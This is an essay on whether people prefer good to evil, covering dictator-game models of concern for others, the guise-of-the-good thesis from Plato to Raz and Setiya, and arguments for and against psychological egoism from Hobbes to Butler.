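# Do people prefer good to evil? Self-interest, moral failure and the evidence about human motives

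## What it would mean to prefer good to evil

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether people prefer good to evil, and over the past half-century psychologists and economists have joined the debate with experiments. The question is whether people reliably bring about the morally better of two outcomes when they could bring about either, and how to interpret the many occasions when they do not. Ordinary honesty and help between strangers suggest that people do prefer good. Selfishness, self-deception, cruelty and weakness of will (doing one thing while judging that another would be better) seem to count against it. The disagreement is partly about human motives and partly about words, since "prefer", "good" and "evil" each have several senses.

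A single act can leave a person's motives unclear. In August 2026 the police in Albany, Georgia, posted a photograph of a man who had picked up $30 from the floor of a Walmart and had not turned it in. According to WLAV-FM's *Walmart shopper finds $30 and ends up on police "wanted" post* (2026), he returned the money, the person who had lost it decided not to pursue charges, and people online mocked the police for looking for him. We can't tell from the news story what the man was thinking. Suppose instead that a different shopper sees a stranger drop three ten-dollar bills, waits until the stranger has turned the corner, and pockets them.

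At least five explanations fit what she did. She may not have seen it as wrong, because she grew up with "finders keepers" or thinks $30 too little to matter. She may have been weak, judging even as she bent down that she ought to call out, but failing to do it. She may have talked herself into it. The economist Matthew Rabin, in a footnote to *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), points out that someone who finds $100 in the street has to estimate whether anyone will trace the owner and whether the local police are corrupt. Those are fair questions, but they can also serve as excuses. She may have put herself first, knowing that the stranger would miss the money and minding a little, but wanting it more. Or she may have wanted the harm, perhaps because the stranger had been rude to her in the queue and she liked the thought of him searching his pockets.

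Philosophers have classified immorality in other ways. Aristotle recognised two basic types, wickedness and moral weakness, and Milo (1984), in *Immorality*, argued for at least six. Hugh LaFollette, in *The Greatest Vice?*, distinguishes people who know they are being selfish from those who do not notice it, who he believes are more numerous. He also takes from Milo the idea of a person who knows that an act is wrong and does it without any misgiving. Such a person need not want anyone to suffer. Our shopper, for example, could be untroubled by the stranger's loss without taking pleasure in it.

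Asking the shopper would not settle the matter. In *Wickedness* (1984), the philosopher Mary Midgley takes up Aristotle's remark that weakness is aware of itself and vice is not. Weak people usually accept that they were weak, while contentedly vicious people tend to justify what they did or dismiss moral questions. If the shopper insists that she did nothing wrong, she may be sincere and mistaken, she may have persuaded herself on the way to the car park, or she may not care.

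### Four things the question can mean

One way to tell whether the shopper preferred evil to good is to look at what she chose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition she preferred keeping the money, whatever she thought or felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that most economists have not gone that far, and treats a preference as a particular person's comparative evaluation.

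We get a different answer if we look at what she judged best. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes partial evaluations, which rank options by one criterion, from total ones, which take in everything the person thinks relevant. The shopper may judge that returning the money is morally better but that keeping it is better overall, in which case she ranks morality below something else. Or she may judge that returning it is better overall and keep it anyway, and only this second case is weakness of will. Hausman holds that total rankings determine choices unless there is "a blunder in execution", which would make weakness of will, if it happens, a kind of slip.

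People also have views about what they would want if they knew the facts and had time to think. The shopper might have run after the stranger had she known that the $30 was for a prescription. Philosophers call such preferences informed, and some, including Fumagalli (2025) in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defend theories that tie a person's welfare to satisfying them. People's choices can differ from their reflective wishes even when they lack no information. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each imperceptibly more painful than the last. Every week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never go back. Each step looks worth taking, yet at the end he would give up the whole fortune to return to zero. Small dishonesties, each tolerable, can likewise add up to a life that the person would not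 have chosen as a whole.

What she wants for its own sake is the hardest of the four things to establish. If she had handed the money back, she might have done it because she cared about the stranger, because she wanted to avoid feeling guilty, or because he was good-looking. Philosophers call a desire for something in itself ultimate, and a desire for something as a means to something else instrumental. May (2012), in *Empirical Work in Moral Psychology*, notes that even people who think all motives are ultimately selfish admit that we care about others, but say we do so only instrumentally.

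Rabin's paper proves that behaviour alone can fail to reveal whether someone has moral preferences or only follows a moral rule. He imagines an agent tempted by an activity that gives her enjoyment *v*, a number between 0 and 1, and has a probability *q* of doing harm of size 1. If she has moral preferences, she weighs the expected harm against her enjoyment and goes ahead when *q* is no greater than *v*. If she has only a moral rule, she cares about her own enjoyment but will not act when the probability of harm exceeds some limit *y*. If *v* and *y* are both 0.3, both agents go ahead when the chance of harm is 30 per cent or less and refrain when it is higher. For any fixed belief about the harm they act identically, although one minds the harm and the other minds breaking a rule. They behave differently only when they can influence what they believe.

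Preference here means a disposition to choose one outcome over another, which may differ from what a person says she prefers, judges to be better or wishes she preferred. This is close to Samuelson's sense but wider, because a disposition shows itself over many occasions and choices on a single occasion do not establish it.

To say that human beings reliably prefer good to evil is to claim that most people do so in most situations. Averages are poor evidence of what most people do, because a group in which everyone gives away a quarter of their money has the same average as a group in which half the members give away half and the rest give nothing. On situations, May describes a study in which people in a part of a shopping mall that smelled pleasant, of fresh baking for instance, helped more than twice as often as people near neutral smells. A single study of this sort may not hold up, but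 few of us would name the smell of cookies as our reason for helping, and a concern for others that came and went with it would hardly be reliable.

The claim that people prefer good to evil must also hold when they are tempted and when nobody is watching. Most people would find it harder to return $10,000 than $30, and someone who behaves well only when observed may want nothing more than a good reputation. Experimenters can test for this by keeping participants anonymous and letting them meet only once. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, regard this design as a sensible conservative strategy, but warn that it can remove important parts of social life. A person may treat an anonymous partner in a laboratory worse or better than she would treat a neighbour.

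### Good, evil and self-interest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* distinguishes a broad concept of evil from a narrow one. In the broad sense, any bad state of affairs, wrongful action or character flaw is an evil, including a toothache or a harmless lie. The narrow sense covers only acts and people that "very, very wrong" seems too weak to describe. Philosophers also separate natural evils, such as hurricanes, from moral evils, which result from what people intend or neglect. Here, evil means moral evil in the broad sense, which includes torture and murder and, barely, the pocketed $30. Good means the morally better outcome among those open to a person, in which others are not harmed, get their fair share and hear the truth.

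People disagree about how much else belongs on the list. In a 1993 study summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife stories about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody. In one, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Participants of lower social and economic status were more inclined to want the man stopped or punished. To someone who thinks such an act gravely wrong, a person who doesn't mind it has failed to prefer the good. Most of the experimental evidence concerns harm, fairness and honesty, where agreement is probably widest, but people disagree even there. If two people do the same amount of work and an experimenter pays them at different, arbitrary rates, one observer may think it fair to split the total equally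 and another to split it in proportion to earnings.

Self-interest means whatever benefits the agent, including money, pleasure, safety, reputation and a good opinion of oneself. Acting on it is not in itself evil. Someone who eats lunch serves her own interest and wrongs nobody, and honesty is often in a person's interest too. The informative cases are therefore those in which self-interest and morality conflict. Even a conflict over money may not be a clean test, because a person who gives up $30 may do so to think of herself as honest, which also counts as self-interest.

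### Putting a number on concern for others

Economists create such a conflict with the dictator game, in which the experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money to divide between herself and a stranger. The stranger cannot refuse the split, retaliate or, in the usual anonymous version, find out who the dictator is. A dictator who cares only about her own money keeps all of it, yet many dictators give some away. The design removes most of the ordinary selfish reasons for generosity, above all the hope of repayment, but not the wish to think well of oneself. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, examines whether this kind of generosity really is evidence of concern for good outcomes.

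In one version of the dictator game, the dictator can either take $6 and leave a stranger $1 or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. The fairer option means giving up $1 so that the stranger gains $4 (Spiekermann 2013, *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*).

Suppose she values each dollar of her own at 1 and each dollar of the stranger's at *w*, the weight on another's payoff. The uneven option is then worth 6 + *w* to her, and the even split is worth 5 + 5*w*. She prefers the even split when 5 + 5*w* exceeds 6 + *w*, which happens when *w* is above one quarter. She can therefore value the stranger's money much less than her own and still prefer the even split, as long as a dollar for him is worth more to her than 25 cents for herself.

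| Weight on the stranger's dollar (*w*) | Value of $6 for me, $1 for you | Value of $5 each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | uneven |
| 0 | 6 | 5 | uneven |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 | uneven |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | indifferent |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | even |

Three people in the table take the $6, although one cares slightly about the stranger, one doesn't care at all, and one would like him to have less. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the amounts. If giving up $1 brought the stranger $20, the person with a weight of 0.1 would give it up and the indifferent person still would not. To find the person with a negative weight, the experimenter can offer a choice between $6 for the dictator with $5 for the stranger and $5 for the dictator with $1 for the stranger, a pair that Kuang and colleagues also used. The second option leaves the dictator $1 worse off and the stranger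 $4 worse off, so it makes sense only for someone whose *w* is below minus one quarter. Economists call this spite, which means making someone else worse off without gaining anything oneself, and often while losing something.

Fehr and Charness instead multiply the dictator's own payoff by 1 − β and the stranger's by β, which puts the threshold for the even split at β = 0.2. The preference is the same, since 0.2 is a quarter of 0.8. They also let the weight depend on whether the chooser is ahead of the other person or behind. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, add a term for whether the other person has behaved badly. They found that participants put much weight on another's payoff when they were ahead, almost none when they were behind, and even less, sometimes a negative weight, after mistreatment. So a person has no single *w* that applies in every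 encounter, and a measurement from one game supports a claim about reliable preference only to the extent that the circumstances are similar. The weight also summarizes choices, and doesn't show whether a dictator with a *w* of 0.5 cares about the stranger or is following a rule about sharing.

### Four answers

Philosophers and psychologists have given four broad answers to the question, some of which are compatible. One is that everyone pursues what seems good to them, so even the shopper saw something good in keeping the money. Another is that everyone ultimately pursues their own interest, so she would have acted from self-interest even if she had returned it. A third is that people do care about the good but care more about other things, so she could care about the stranger and still want the $30 more. The last is that some people want evil for its own sake, and would have kept the money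 for the pleasure of watching the stranger search for it.

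## The view that everyone pursues what seems good to them

Philosophers who defend the guise of the good think that whatever a person wants or intentionally does appears good to that person in some respect. Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant all held some form of this view. It implies that the shopper must have seen some good in the $30, such as the dinner it would buy. Whether this is a cheerful view of human beings depends on what "good" means.

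### Socrates' argument in the *Meno*

In Plato's *Meno*, the young aristocrat Meno proposes that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them. He agrees with Socrates that anyone who desires fine things desires good ones. When Socrates asks whether everyone desires good things, Meno says no. He thinks some people desire bad things because they mistake them for good ones, while others desire them knowing they are bad.

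In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates first considers people who mistake bad things for good. They want what they suppose to be good, so they don't desire anything bad as such. He then turns to people who supposedly know that what they desire is bad. He and Meno agree that to desire something is to desire to possess it. Anyone who expects a bad thing to benefit its possessor doesn't know that it is bad, and so belongs with the mistaken. The remaining people know that the thing will harm them. But harm makes people miserable in proportion to the harm, and miserable people are "ill-starred", in Lamb's 1924 translation. Meno can't think of anyone who wishes to be miserable and ill-starred, so he concedes that nobody desires what is bad.

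He concedes too easily. A smoker may know that cigarettes will make her ill, not want to be ill, and still want a cigarette. Socrates has shown at most that nobody wants misery for its own sake, and people may still want things they know will bring it. His argument also concerns only things that are bad for the person who gets them. The shopper's $30 does her no harm that she can see, and a stranger bears the loss. To show that she is mistaken, Socrates would have to show that dishonesty harms the dishonest person, as he tries to do in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*.

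Scholars still disagree about what Socrates means when he says that all people desire the good, according to *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6* (2006). On the subjectivist interpretation, people desire things because they think those things are good. A stronger reading is possible, in which people want what is really good, so someone who pursues a bad thing by mistake fails to get what they wanted. Either way, Socrates goes on to argue that since everyone desires good things but not everyone has virtue, this desire cannot be part of virtue, and good and bad people must differ in some other way.

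### Aquinas and the saucer of mud

Medieval philosophers held that whatever people desire, they desire *sub specie boni*, under the aspect or appearance of the good. Aquinas explained this by treating the will as the kind of appetite that follows reason. On his account, the will moves towards things as the mind presents them, so something that isn't good can attract it if the person sees it as good. He also counted the pleasant and the useful as kinds of good alongside the worthy, which makes his version much broader than the argument in the *Meno*. A person can will something because it is good for somebody else, or because it tastes nice.

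Orsi notes in *The modern guise of the good* that historians have written mostly about the ancient and medieval versions of this view, leaving the impression that later philosophers forgot it. In the twentieth century Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made the idea central to the philosophy of action again. Anscombe's *Intention* contains the idea's most famous defence. She held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Someone who has shot a sheriff can answer "because I wanted to avoid arrest". If he answers that the pressure of his finger was enough to release the bullet, he has misunderstood the question.

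Anscombe then imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything. They try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps he likes the smell, or it reminds him of a river. If he rejects all such suggestions, and adds that philosophers have taught us that anything can be an object of desire, Anscombe thinks he is talking "fair nonsense". Until he tells us what is desirable about the mud, we don't know what it would mean for him to want it.

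In *Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum (2013), who defends the thesis, thinks the example is poor. A saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, and "I want a saucer of mud" may sound odd for the same reason as "I believe a saucer of mud". Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, quotes a case from Philip Clark that avoids this flaw. A man spray-paints his left shoe so that it will weigh slightly more than the right one. He isn't making art, nobody is going to weigh the shoes, and he can't see why anyone would ask. We know what effect he wants and still don't understand him. Most of us would keep looking for the point, though an opponent of the thesis can insist that this is a coherent desire that nobody happens to have.

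Part of the appeal of Anscombe's view is that it makes wanting resemble believing. Nobody can pay you to believe that grass is blue. Gregory (2013), in *The Guise of Reasons*, points out that nobody can pay you to want to eat mud either, if nothing counts in favor of eating it. If someone offers you money to eat it, you may want to, but then the money counts in favor of eating it.

Joseph Raz's *On the Guise of the Good* (2008) gives the argument in a more general form. People who act intentionally know what they are doing, but so does someone who watches himself slip on the ice. When the act is intentional, the person's beliefs about it lead him to do it and guide him until it is done. That suggests he approves of something about it, and we take what we approve of to have some value. Raz thinks an intention consists partly in believing that there is some good in the act, just as fear consists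 partly in believing that one is in danger.

### One squash player, three versions

Defenders of the guise of the good disagree about what has to appear good, and about what "appear" and "good" mean. A case from the philosopher Gary Watson illustrates these differences. A man who has just lost at squash feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face, but he doesn't believe that doing so would have any value.

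Tenenbaum applies the thesis to every desire, so he has to find something good in the squash player's desire to hit his opponent. He does so by treating desires as appearances. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line still looks longer even to someone who has measured them. In the same way, hitting the opponent looks good to the player for a moment, although he believes that it isn't. An intention, by contrast, is an overall verdict about what to do, and the player never reaches that verdict.

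Raz applies the thesis only to intentions, and holds that people who intend to do something must believe there is some good in it. A man who wants to hit his opponent with his racket, but puts it away and shakes hands, is therefore no counterexample. The belief need not be in anyone's thoughts at the time. Raz says he believes his mother was 30 when he was born, but he hadn't thought about it for some twenty years. He also leaves out things people do idly, such as running a hand through their hair while talking, because they don't set out to do them. Gregory objects to restricting the thesis to intentions or actions, since our intentions come from our desires. If only intentions had to match what we think good, some of our desires could never move us to act.

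Gregory himself holds that the squash player believes, however briefly, that his opponent deserves to be hit. The player need only think that there is a reason to hit him, not that doing so would be good in any way. Gregory therefore replaces the guise of the good with a guise of reasons, the view that we want to act only in ways we believe we have some reason to act. One of his best examples, taken from Raz, is a miner who votes against closing a colliery. When someone suggests that he must have some hope of saving it, the miner replies that he has none, "just principles". He thinks his vote is right, but also that no good will come of it.

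Raz replies that the miner has a narrower idea of value than philosophers do, and that acting on a sound principle is one way for an act to have value. He also thinks that we can't tell one reason from another without thinking about goods. If an action will save Abe's life and also protect a beautiful picture, we have two reasons to do it because it does two kinds of good. Gregory can reply that even if reasons and values always go together, someone may believe in a reason without believing in a corresponding good, and the thesis is about what people believe. That seems right to me as a point about belief, and it makes the reasons version easier to defend. It also takes the thesis still further from anything we would ordinarily call good.

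### Good in some respect

Tenenbaum warns against reading "good" as "morally good". The thesis is consistent with a psychopath who has no interest in morality, or a person who admits that his act is wrong, so long as he sees something good in what he does. Raz says the thesis "does not express optimism about human nature". In one of his examples, a woman kills her uncle for his money and sees some good in the killing because inheriting a fortune is a benefit. In another, a man beats up a stranger because the stranger is a foreigner, and can give no further reason. Raz thinks that this man also treats his reason as showing some value in what he does, although there is none.

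In one of Raz's cases, Ignatius puts a bomb on a passenger plane to destroy incriminating documents, knowing for certain that everyone on board will die. He sees no good in their deaths and would have been just as happy if the plane had been empty. Raz holds that Ignatius kills them intentionally, so he has to adjust the thesis. On the adjusted version, a person who acts intentionally must see a reason either for that act or for something else by which he knows he will be doing it. Ignatius meets this condition because he sees a reason to destroy the documents.

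All five explanations of the shopper's conduct also pass the test. If she was weak, she saw something good in having $30, and if she wanted the stranger to suffer, she saw something good in that. The thesis also sets no limit on *w*, the weight a person puts on someone else's money. It allows for a dictator with a weight of 0.5, who sees some good in the stranger's having more, as well as one with a weight of minus 0.5, who sees some good in his having less. To learn whether people prefer morally better outcomes, we need to know which goods they see and how they rank them, and the guise of the good specifies neither. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates makes the much stronger claim that no one knowingly chooses the worse course.

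Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition have tried to derive morality from this view. They reason that if I must regard my purposes as good, I must also regard the freedom to pursue them as good, and then I cannot consistently deny that other people's freedom is good too. Bernard Williams rejected the first step, that I must regard my purposes as good, as Orsi explains in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*. Williams thought that calling something good means taking up a point of view, however hazy, from which other people could agree, and that wanting something does not require this. The shopper can want the $30 without supposing that anyone else should think it good that she has it, or even that it is good for her in the long run. Even if the Kantian argument showed that she is inconsistent in ignoring the stranger, she might ignore him anyway.

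Defenders also disagree about whether people pursue what seems good for themselves or what seems good without qualification. On a common reading, Aristotle held the first view and Kant the second. Schueler, in a review of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, thinks that most defenders want the unqualified sense but still need to explain why that is the right one. The view attributed to Aristotle, that everyone pursues their own apparent benefit, comes close to the claim that everyone is ultimately self-interested, while the view attributed to Kant leaves open whether anyone is.

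### Acting for a reason one thinks no good

The objection that has most occupied defenders in recent years comes from Kieran Setiya. He starts from the fact that "reason" can mean either a consideration that counts in favour of an act or whatever consideration the person acted on. Kirwin, in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, quotes his example of a man who runs out of a burning house in his underwear, leaving his family inside. A bystander points out that the fire is a reason to rescue them. The man agrees, and says that the danger does nothing to justify his running away but is the reason why he is running. Michael Stocker, and Velleman in *The Guise of the Good*, raise a different objection, that some people want things because they are bad.

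Most people accept that others sometimes act for reasons that don't justify what they do. "He is running because the house is on fire" can be true even if the fire doesn't justify running. Setiya argues that nothing more follows when the man says this of himself. So the man can believe that he is running because of the fire without believing that anything speaks in favour of running.

Tenenbaum replies that two claims can be consistent even if nobody can coherently believe both about himself. For example, it may be raining while I don't believe that it is, but I can't sensibly say "it is raining and I don't believe it". This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The reply blocks the inference from what we can say about the runner to what he can say about himself, but it does not prove that his state of mind is impossible, and for that we have to look at cases.

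The burning house is not Setiya's best example, because staying alive is so plainly good. Gregory suggests that the man does think he has a reason to run, but doesn't mention it because it is trivial beside his reason to go back. Another of Setiya's examples is harder to explain away. Someone who has resolved to quit smoking at midnight decides to smoke a whole pack first, because he won't be able to tomorrow. He knows that he won't enjoy it and that the deadline doesn't justify it. Kirwin finds this true to life, and compares it to finishing the last mouthfuls of a rich dessert that has stopped tasting good. The smoker isn't acting compulsively, since he could flush the pack down the toilet at any point. Kirwin thinks we should believe him when he says that he sees no good in smoking it.

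Kirwin nonetheless defends part of the thesis. The man outside the burning house sees the fire as no reason at all to run, so if we ask why he is running, he can only repeat that there is a fire. He talks about himself much as an onlooker would. Kirwin concludes that he acts intentionally only in a qualified sense, and that full-blooded intentional action involves seeing some good in what one does. Raz argues for a similar conclusion from the case of Jill, who might be said to have killed her uncle out of jealousy, in a rage, or to inherit his money. He holds that only the last of these explains why she decided to do it and didn't resist the pull, and that Setiya has no way to mark the difference. Schueler objects that a bitter person might decide to do something on the ground that it will ruin things for her, while seeing that this is no recommendation. Insisting that she must see it as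 one assumes what Raz set out to prove.

Setiya also doubts that seeing an act as good makes sense of it. Raz had written that he cannot choose to have coffee because he loves Sophocles. If a woman did drink coffee for that reason, being told that she thinks loving Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee would not help us understand her. Boswell gives a real example. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming, and it struck him that he should kneel in front of it. He did, and the car screeched to a halt. He couldn't tell the driver why, and about 25 years later he still didn't know. He didn't recall being sad at the time. Kneeling had seemed the thing to do, but that didn't help him understand why he did it.

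Boswell answers that a person has to see a particular kind of good in the act. If the coffee drinker thinks that she is honouring Sophocles, she has a strange theory about honour, but we can understand her. We could also understand Dave if he had believed that kneeling would save five children lying further down the road. But Dave had no reason of his own for kneeling, so the thesis, which concerns acts done for reasons, doesn't apply to him. This rescues Anscombe's argument, though it means admitting that an adult can knowingly walk into the path of a car without the thesis applying to him.

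### Children and animals

A thirsty dog or baby wants water, but neither has any idea of value. If wanting something involves thinking it good, it seems they can't want anything, which is absurd.

Raz is untroubled because his thesis covers only creatures that use concepts. Animals without concepts may act intentionally, he says, but under very different conditions. Small children are still acquiring the relevant beliefs, and adults help by treating them as if they already held those beliefs. Adults don't need the philosopher's concept of the good, as long as they see the particular thing, such as the warmth of the fire, as a point in favour of moving closer.

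Tenenbaum wants the view to cover animals such as dogs. *The Guise of the Good*, a survey article, explains his suggestion that desire is related to the good as belief is related to truth. Believing that it is raining is already taking it to be true, so it doesn't require a second belief that "it is raining" is true. Likewise, on his view, a dog that wants water already takes it to be good, without needing the thought that water is good. Jennifer Hawkins has argued instead that infants have evaluative impressions, in which a response such as grabbing a toy feels to them as though it makes sense.

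Boswell sees a difficulty for anyone who adopts Tenenbaum's answer and relies on Anscombe's. We could make sense of the coffee drinker only once we knew that she was honouring someone, a specific good she had in mind. If goodness is only the way a desire presents its object, and not part of what she has in mind, it is hard to see how it could make her action intelligible to her. So the version that most easily allows for the dog's desires has the most trouble explaining the saucer of mud. Boswell hopes that creatures without concepts can still represent things as good, roughly as they can see colours without having words for them.

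### What could count against it

Schueler reports that several defenders of the guise of the good regard it as a conceptual or metaphysical thesis about what action is, which examples can no more refute than they can refute a definition. Raz compares it to the truth that bachelors are unmarried. If Johnny believes that his brother is a bachelor, we credit him with believing that his brother is unmarried, without asking for separate evidence. In the same way, when Johnny sits in the bath pretending to be a fish and denies that there is anything good about it, the fact that he is doing it on purpose is some evidence that he thinks there is.

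One objection to this view is that it is empty. Hobbes called good whatever a person desires, and on that definition everyone pursues the good automatically. If we instead define the good as something specific, such as pleasure, the view is false, because people pursue other things. Tenenbaum and others look for a middle course, on which "good" has a meaning of its own but doesn't amount to a full theory of what is valuable. Gregory raises a more practical version of the worry, that if our only evidence of what people think is good is what they want, we can't use what they think is good to explain what they want.

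Raz lets evidence decide particular cases. He accepts that a kleptomaniac who steals a tin of gherkins from a supermarket sees no reason to take it, because we know that kleptomaniacs steal things they don't need and are eager to be rid of afterwards. He says that we shouldn't attribute a belief to anyone on the basis of a single indicator. He also thinks that people who act for a reason would reconsider it if they learned of some drawback. Jill, for example, would at least pause if she found out that she would never sleep again. An experimenter could test for this. Suppose a defender says that the smoker with his last pack secretly values a fitting farewell. We could offer the smoker a better one, a single excellent cigar at five to midnight, and see whether he puts the pack down. If he doesn't, and if he also ignores substitutes for every other good that the defender proposes, it becomes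 hard to maintain that he sees any good in smoking the pack.

One smoker would not refute the thesis, since Raz expects exceptions and thinks a theory of action without them would be suspect. He requires only that whatever makes a case an exception also makes it less than fully intentional. But if a large share of careful, planned, uncoerced conduct were like the smoker's, he would have to say that most of what people deliberately do is defective as action, and it would be more natural to conclude that his account of action was wrong. Setiya hopes to show that it is wrong by offering a better theory instead, on which people who act for a reason need only know why they are acting and need not approve of anything.

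Setiya allows that human beings may tend to act for reasons they regard as good, in the loose sense in which birds lay eggs although many birds never do. This version of the view makes no claim about the nature of action, and researchers could investigate it by counting how often people behave like Dave or the smoker. *The Guise of the Good* objects that the claim would then matter no more than the observation that humans tend to find partners and build shelters.

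## The view that everyone ultimately pursues their own interest

A person can see some good in everything she does and still be looking out only for herself. Psychological egoists think that everyone's ultimate desires are self-interested, and that we care about others only as a means to satisfying those desires. This is a claim about why people help one another, so egoists need not think that people ought to be selfish.

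Thomas Hobbes states the view in *Leviathan* (1651), while explaining why we should be grateful for gifts. Giving is voluntary, he writes, and "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". If givers find that they gain nothing, they will stop giving, and trust and mutual help will end too. His friend John Aubrey tells how Hobbes once gave sixpence to an old beggar, and a clergyman asked whether he would have done so if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes, because it pained him to think of the old man's misery, and the money eased his own pain as well as the beggar's.

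The satirist Bernard Mandeville wrote that there is no merit in saving a baby about to drop into a fire, because watching it fall "would have caused a pain, which self-preservation compelled us to prevent" (quoted in Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century French writer of maxims, called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain" in which we hope to gain something for ourselves. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes La Rochefoucauld's view as the orthodox one in Western thought.

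Hobbes's sixpence and Mandeville's baby both fit hedonism, the version of egoism on which we ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. Other egoists think we also ultimately want wealth, fame or a good opinion of ourselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, egoism was arguably the dominant view of human motives in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century. Bentham, Mill and Nietzsche favoured some form of egoism, while Butler, Hume, Rousseau and Adam Smith thought people sometimes care about others for their own sake.

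If egoists are right, people may still do good fairly often, since most of us can't bear to see a baby burn. But they would do it only while they got something out of it, and would stop if they could get the same thing with less effort. For example, if Hobbes gave money to the beggar only to stop feeling bad, he could have crossed the street instead.

### A benefit behind every kind act

The best argument for egoism is that we can find a benefit to the helper behind any act of kindness. Batson and Shaw set out this argument, though they reject egoism. A man who does a friend a favour may want to keep the friendship or expect a favour in return. If nobody is watching, he may want to feel kind, to avoid guilt, or to relieve his distress at seeing someone in trouble. Even dying for others can bring a benefit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be escaping the shame of letting his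 comrades die, or hoping for their admiration or a reward in heaven, or he may have misjudged the danger.

Egoists can then appeal to simplicity. If self-interest could explain every kind act, and concern for others only some, a theory with one kind of motive would be better than a theory with two. Batson and Shaw accept this reasoning, and think egoism was the prudent conclusion until experiments gave us grounds to doubt it.

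But someone can benefit from an act without having done it for the benefit. A girl who plays football because she loves the game also gets fit. To tell whether someone acts for a benefit, we need to know how their desires depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. She therefore wants to go to Main Street, and that desire, with further beliefs, leads her to want to turn left at the corner. Both desires are instrumental, but not all desires can be, or the chain would never begin. Egoists think that every chain begins with a desire for one's own benefit.

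We can't observe a person's ultimate motive, but we can often infer it. Batson and Shaw give the example of Suzie, who loves music, and her colleague Frank, who is homely but well off. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, and he wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. He can't tell from that morning alone. Over lunch, Suzie's father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. She lost interest in Frank once she could get to the concert without him, so he had been a means of getting there. If she had invited him, he would have had some reason to think that she liked him.

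### Butler's replies

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who later became a bishop, answered the egoists in a book of sermons in 1726. Hedonists say that we help others because it feels good, and in his most famous reply Butler asks why it feels good. A hungry man enjoys eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because he has an appetite for food and none for stones. In the same way, a woman who is pleased that a stranger has got his money back must already have wanted him to have it, or the news would not have pleased her. Her pleasure therefore depends on a desire for something other than pleasure.

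Batson and Shaw similarly separate two claims, both called hedonism. The weak claim is that people feel pleasure whenever they reach a goal. The strong claim is that pleasure is always the goal. Philosophers who argued against Auguste Comte, who coined the word "altruism" in the nineteenth century, relied on the weak claim. They said that anyone who succeeded in helping another would be pleased, so the act would be selfish. The weak claim may well be true, but it doesn't imply the strong one, and only the strong one is incompatible with altruism.

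Butler doesn't refute the strong claim, though. Some pleasures come without any earlier desire, such as enjoying the smell when walking past a bakery. A hedonist could say that nature or upbringing has made other people's relief pleasant to us in the same way, and that we have learned to seek it out as we might learn to walk past the bakery. So Butler shows only that the pleasure of helping is no evidence for egoism.

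Butler has another argument against Hobbes, who had written that charity is the delight people take in their own power when they find they can help others as well as themselves. Butler points out that we sometimes wish a person some good that we can't provide, and are glad when somebody else provides it. Delight in our own power can't explain that. He adds that cruelty is also an exercise of power, so on Hobbes's account it is hard to see what distinguishes a kind man from a cruel one.

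Butler also observes that people who want revenge often want another person to suffer. This desire is neither kind nor self-interested, since the avenger may gain nothing and may ruin himself. An egoist can reply that the avenger wants the pleasure of revenge, but that pleasure again presupposes that he wanted his enemy to suffer. If anyone wants this for its own sake, egoism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other desires that are neither self-interested nor aimed at anyone's welfare, such as the desires to preserve great works of art, to do one's duty and to obey God. Refuting egoism therefore isn't enough to show that anyone is altruistic.

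Some desires are hard to classify as self-interested or altruistic. Stephen Stich and colleagues give the example of wanting to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering. A person with this desire wants her friend to feel better and also wants to be the one who helps. We could find out which she wants more by seeing how she reacts when someone else helps first.

### Why natural selection does not settle the matter

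Some people think evolutionary biology has already shown that the egoists are right. They argue that selfish rivals would out-breed any unselfish creature that appeared, so any altruism we see must be an illusion. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed".

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in *Unto Others* (1998) that biologists use the word "altruism" in another sense. For a biologist, an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness, roughly the number of descendants it will have, and raises the fitness of others. Even an organism with no mind can do this. The altruism that egoists deny is an ultimate desire for another's welfare, and a creature can have such a desire without being altruistic in the biologist's sense. For example, a mother who wants her child to be well for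 the child's sake usually increases the number of her own descendants by looking after the child. Natural selection could easily have favoured mothers like her.

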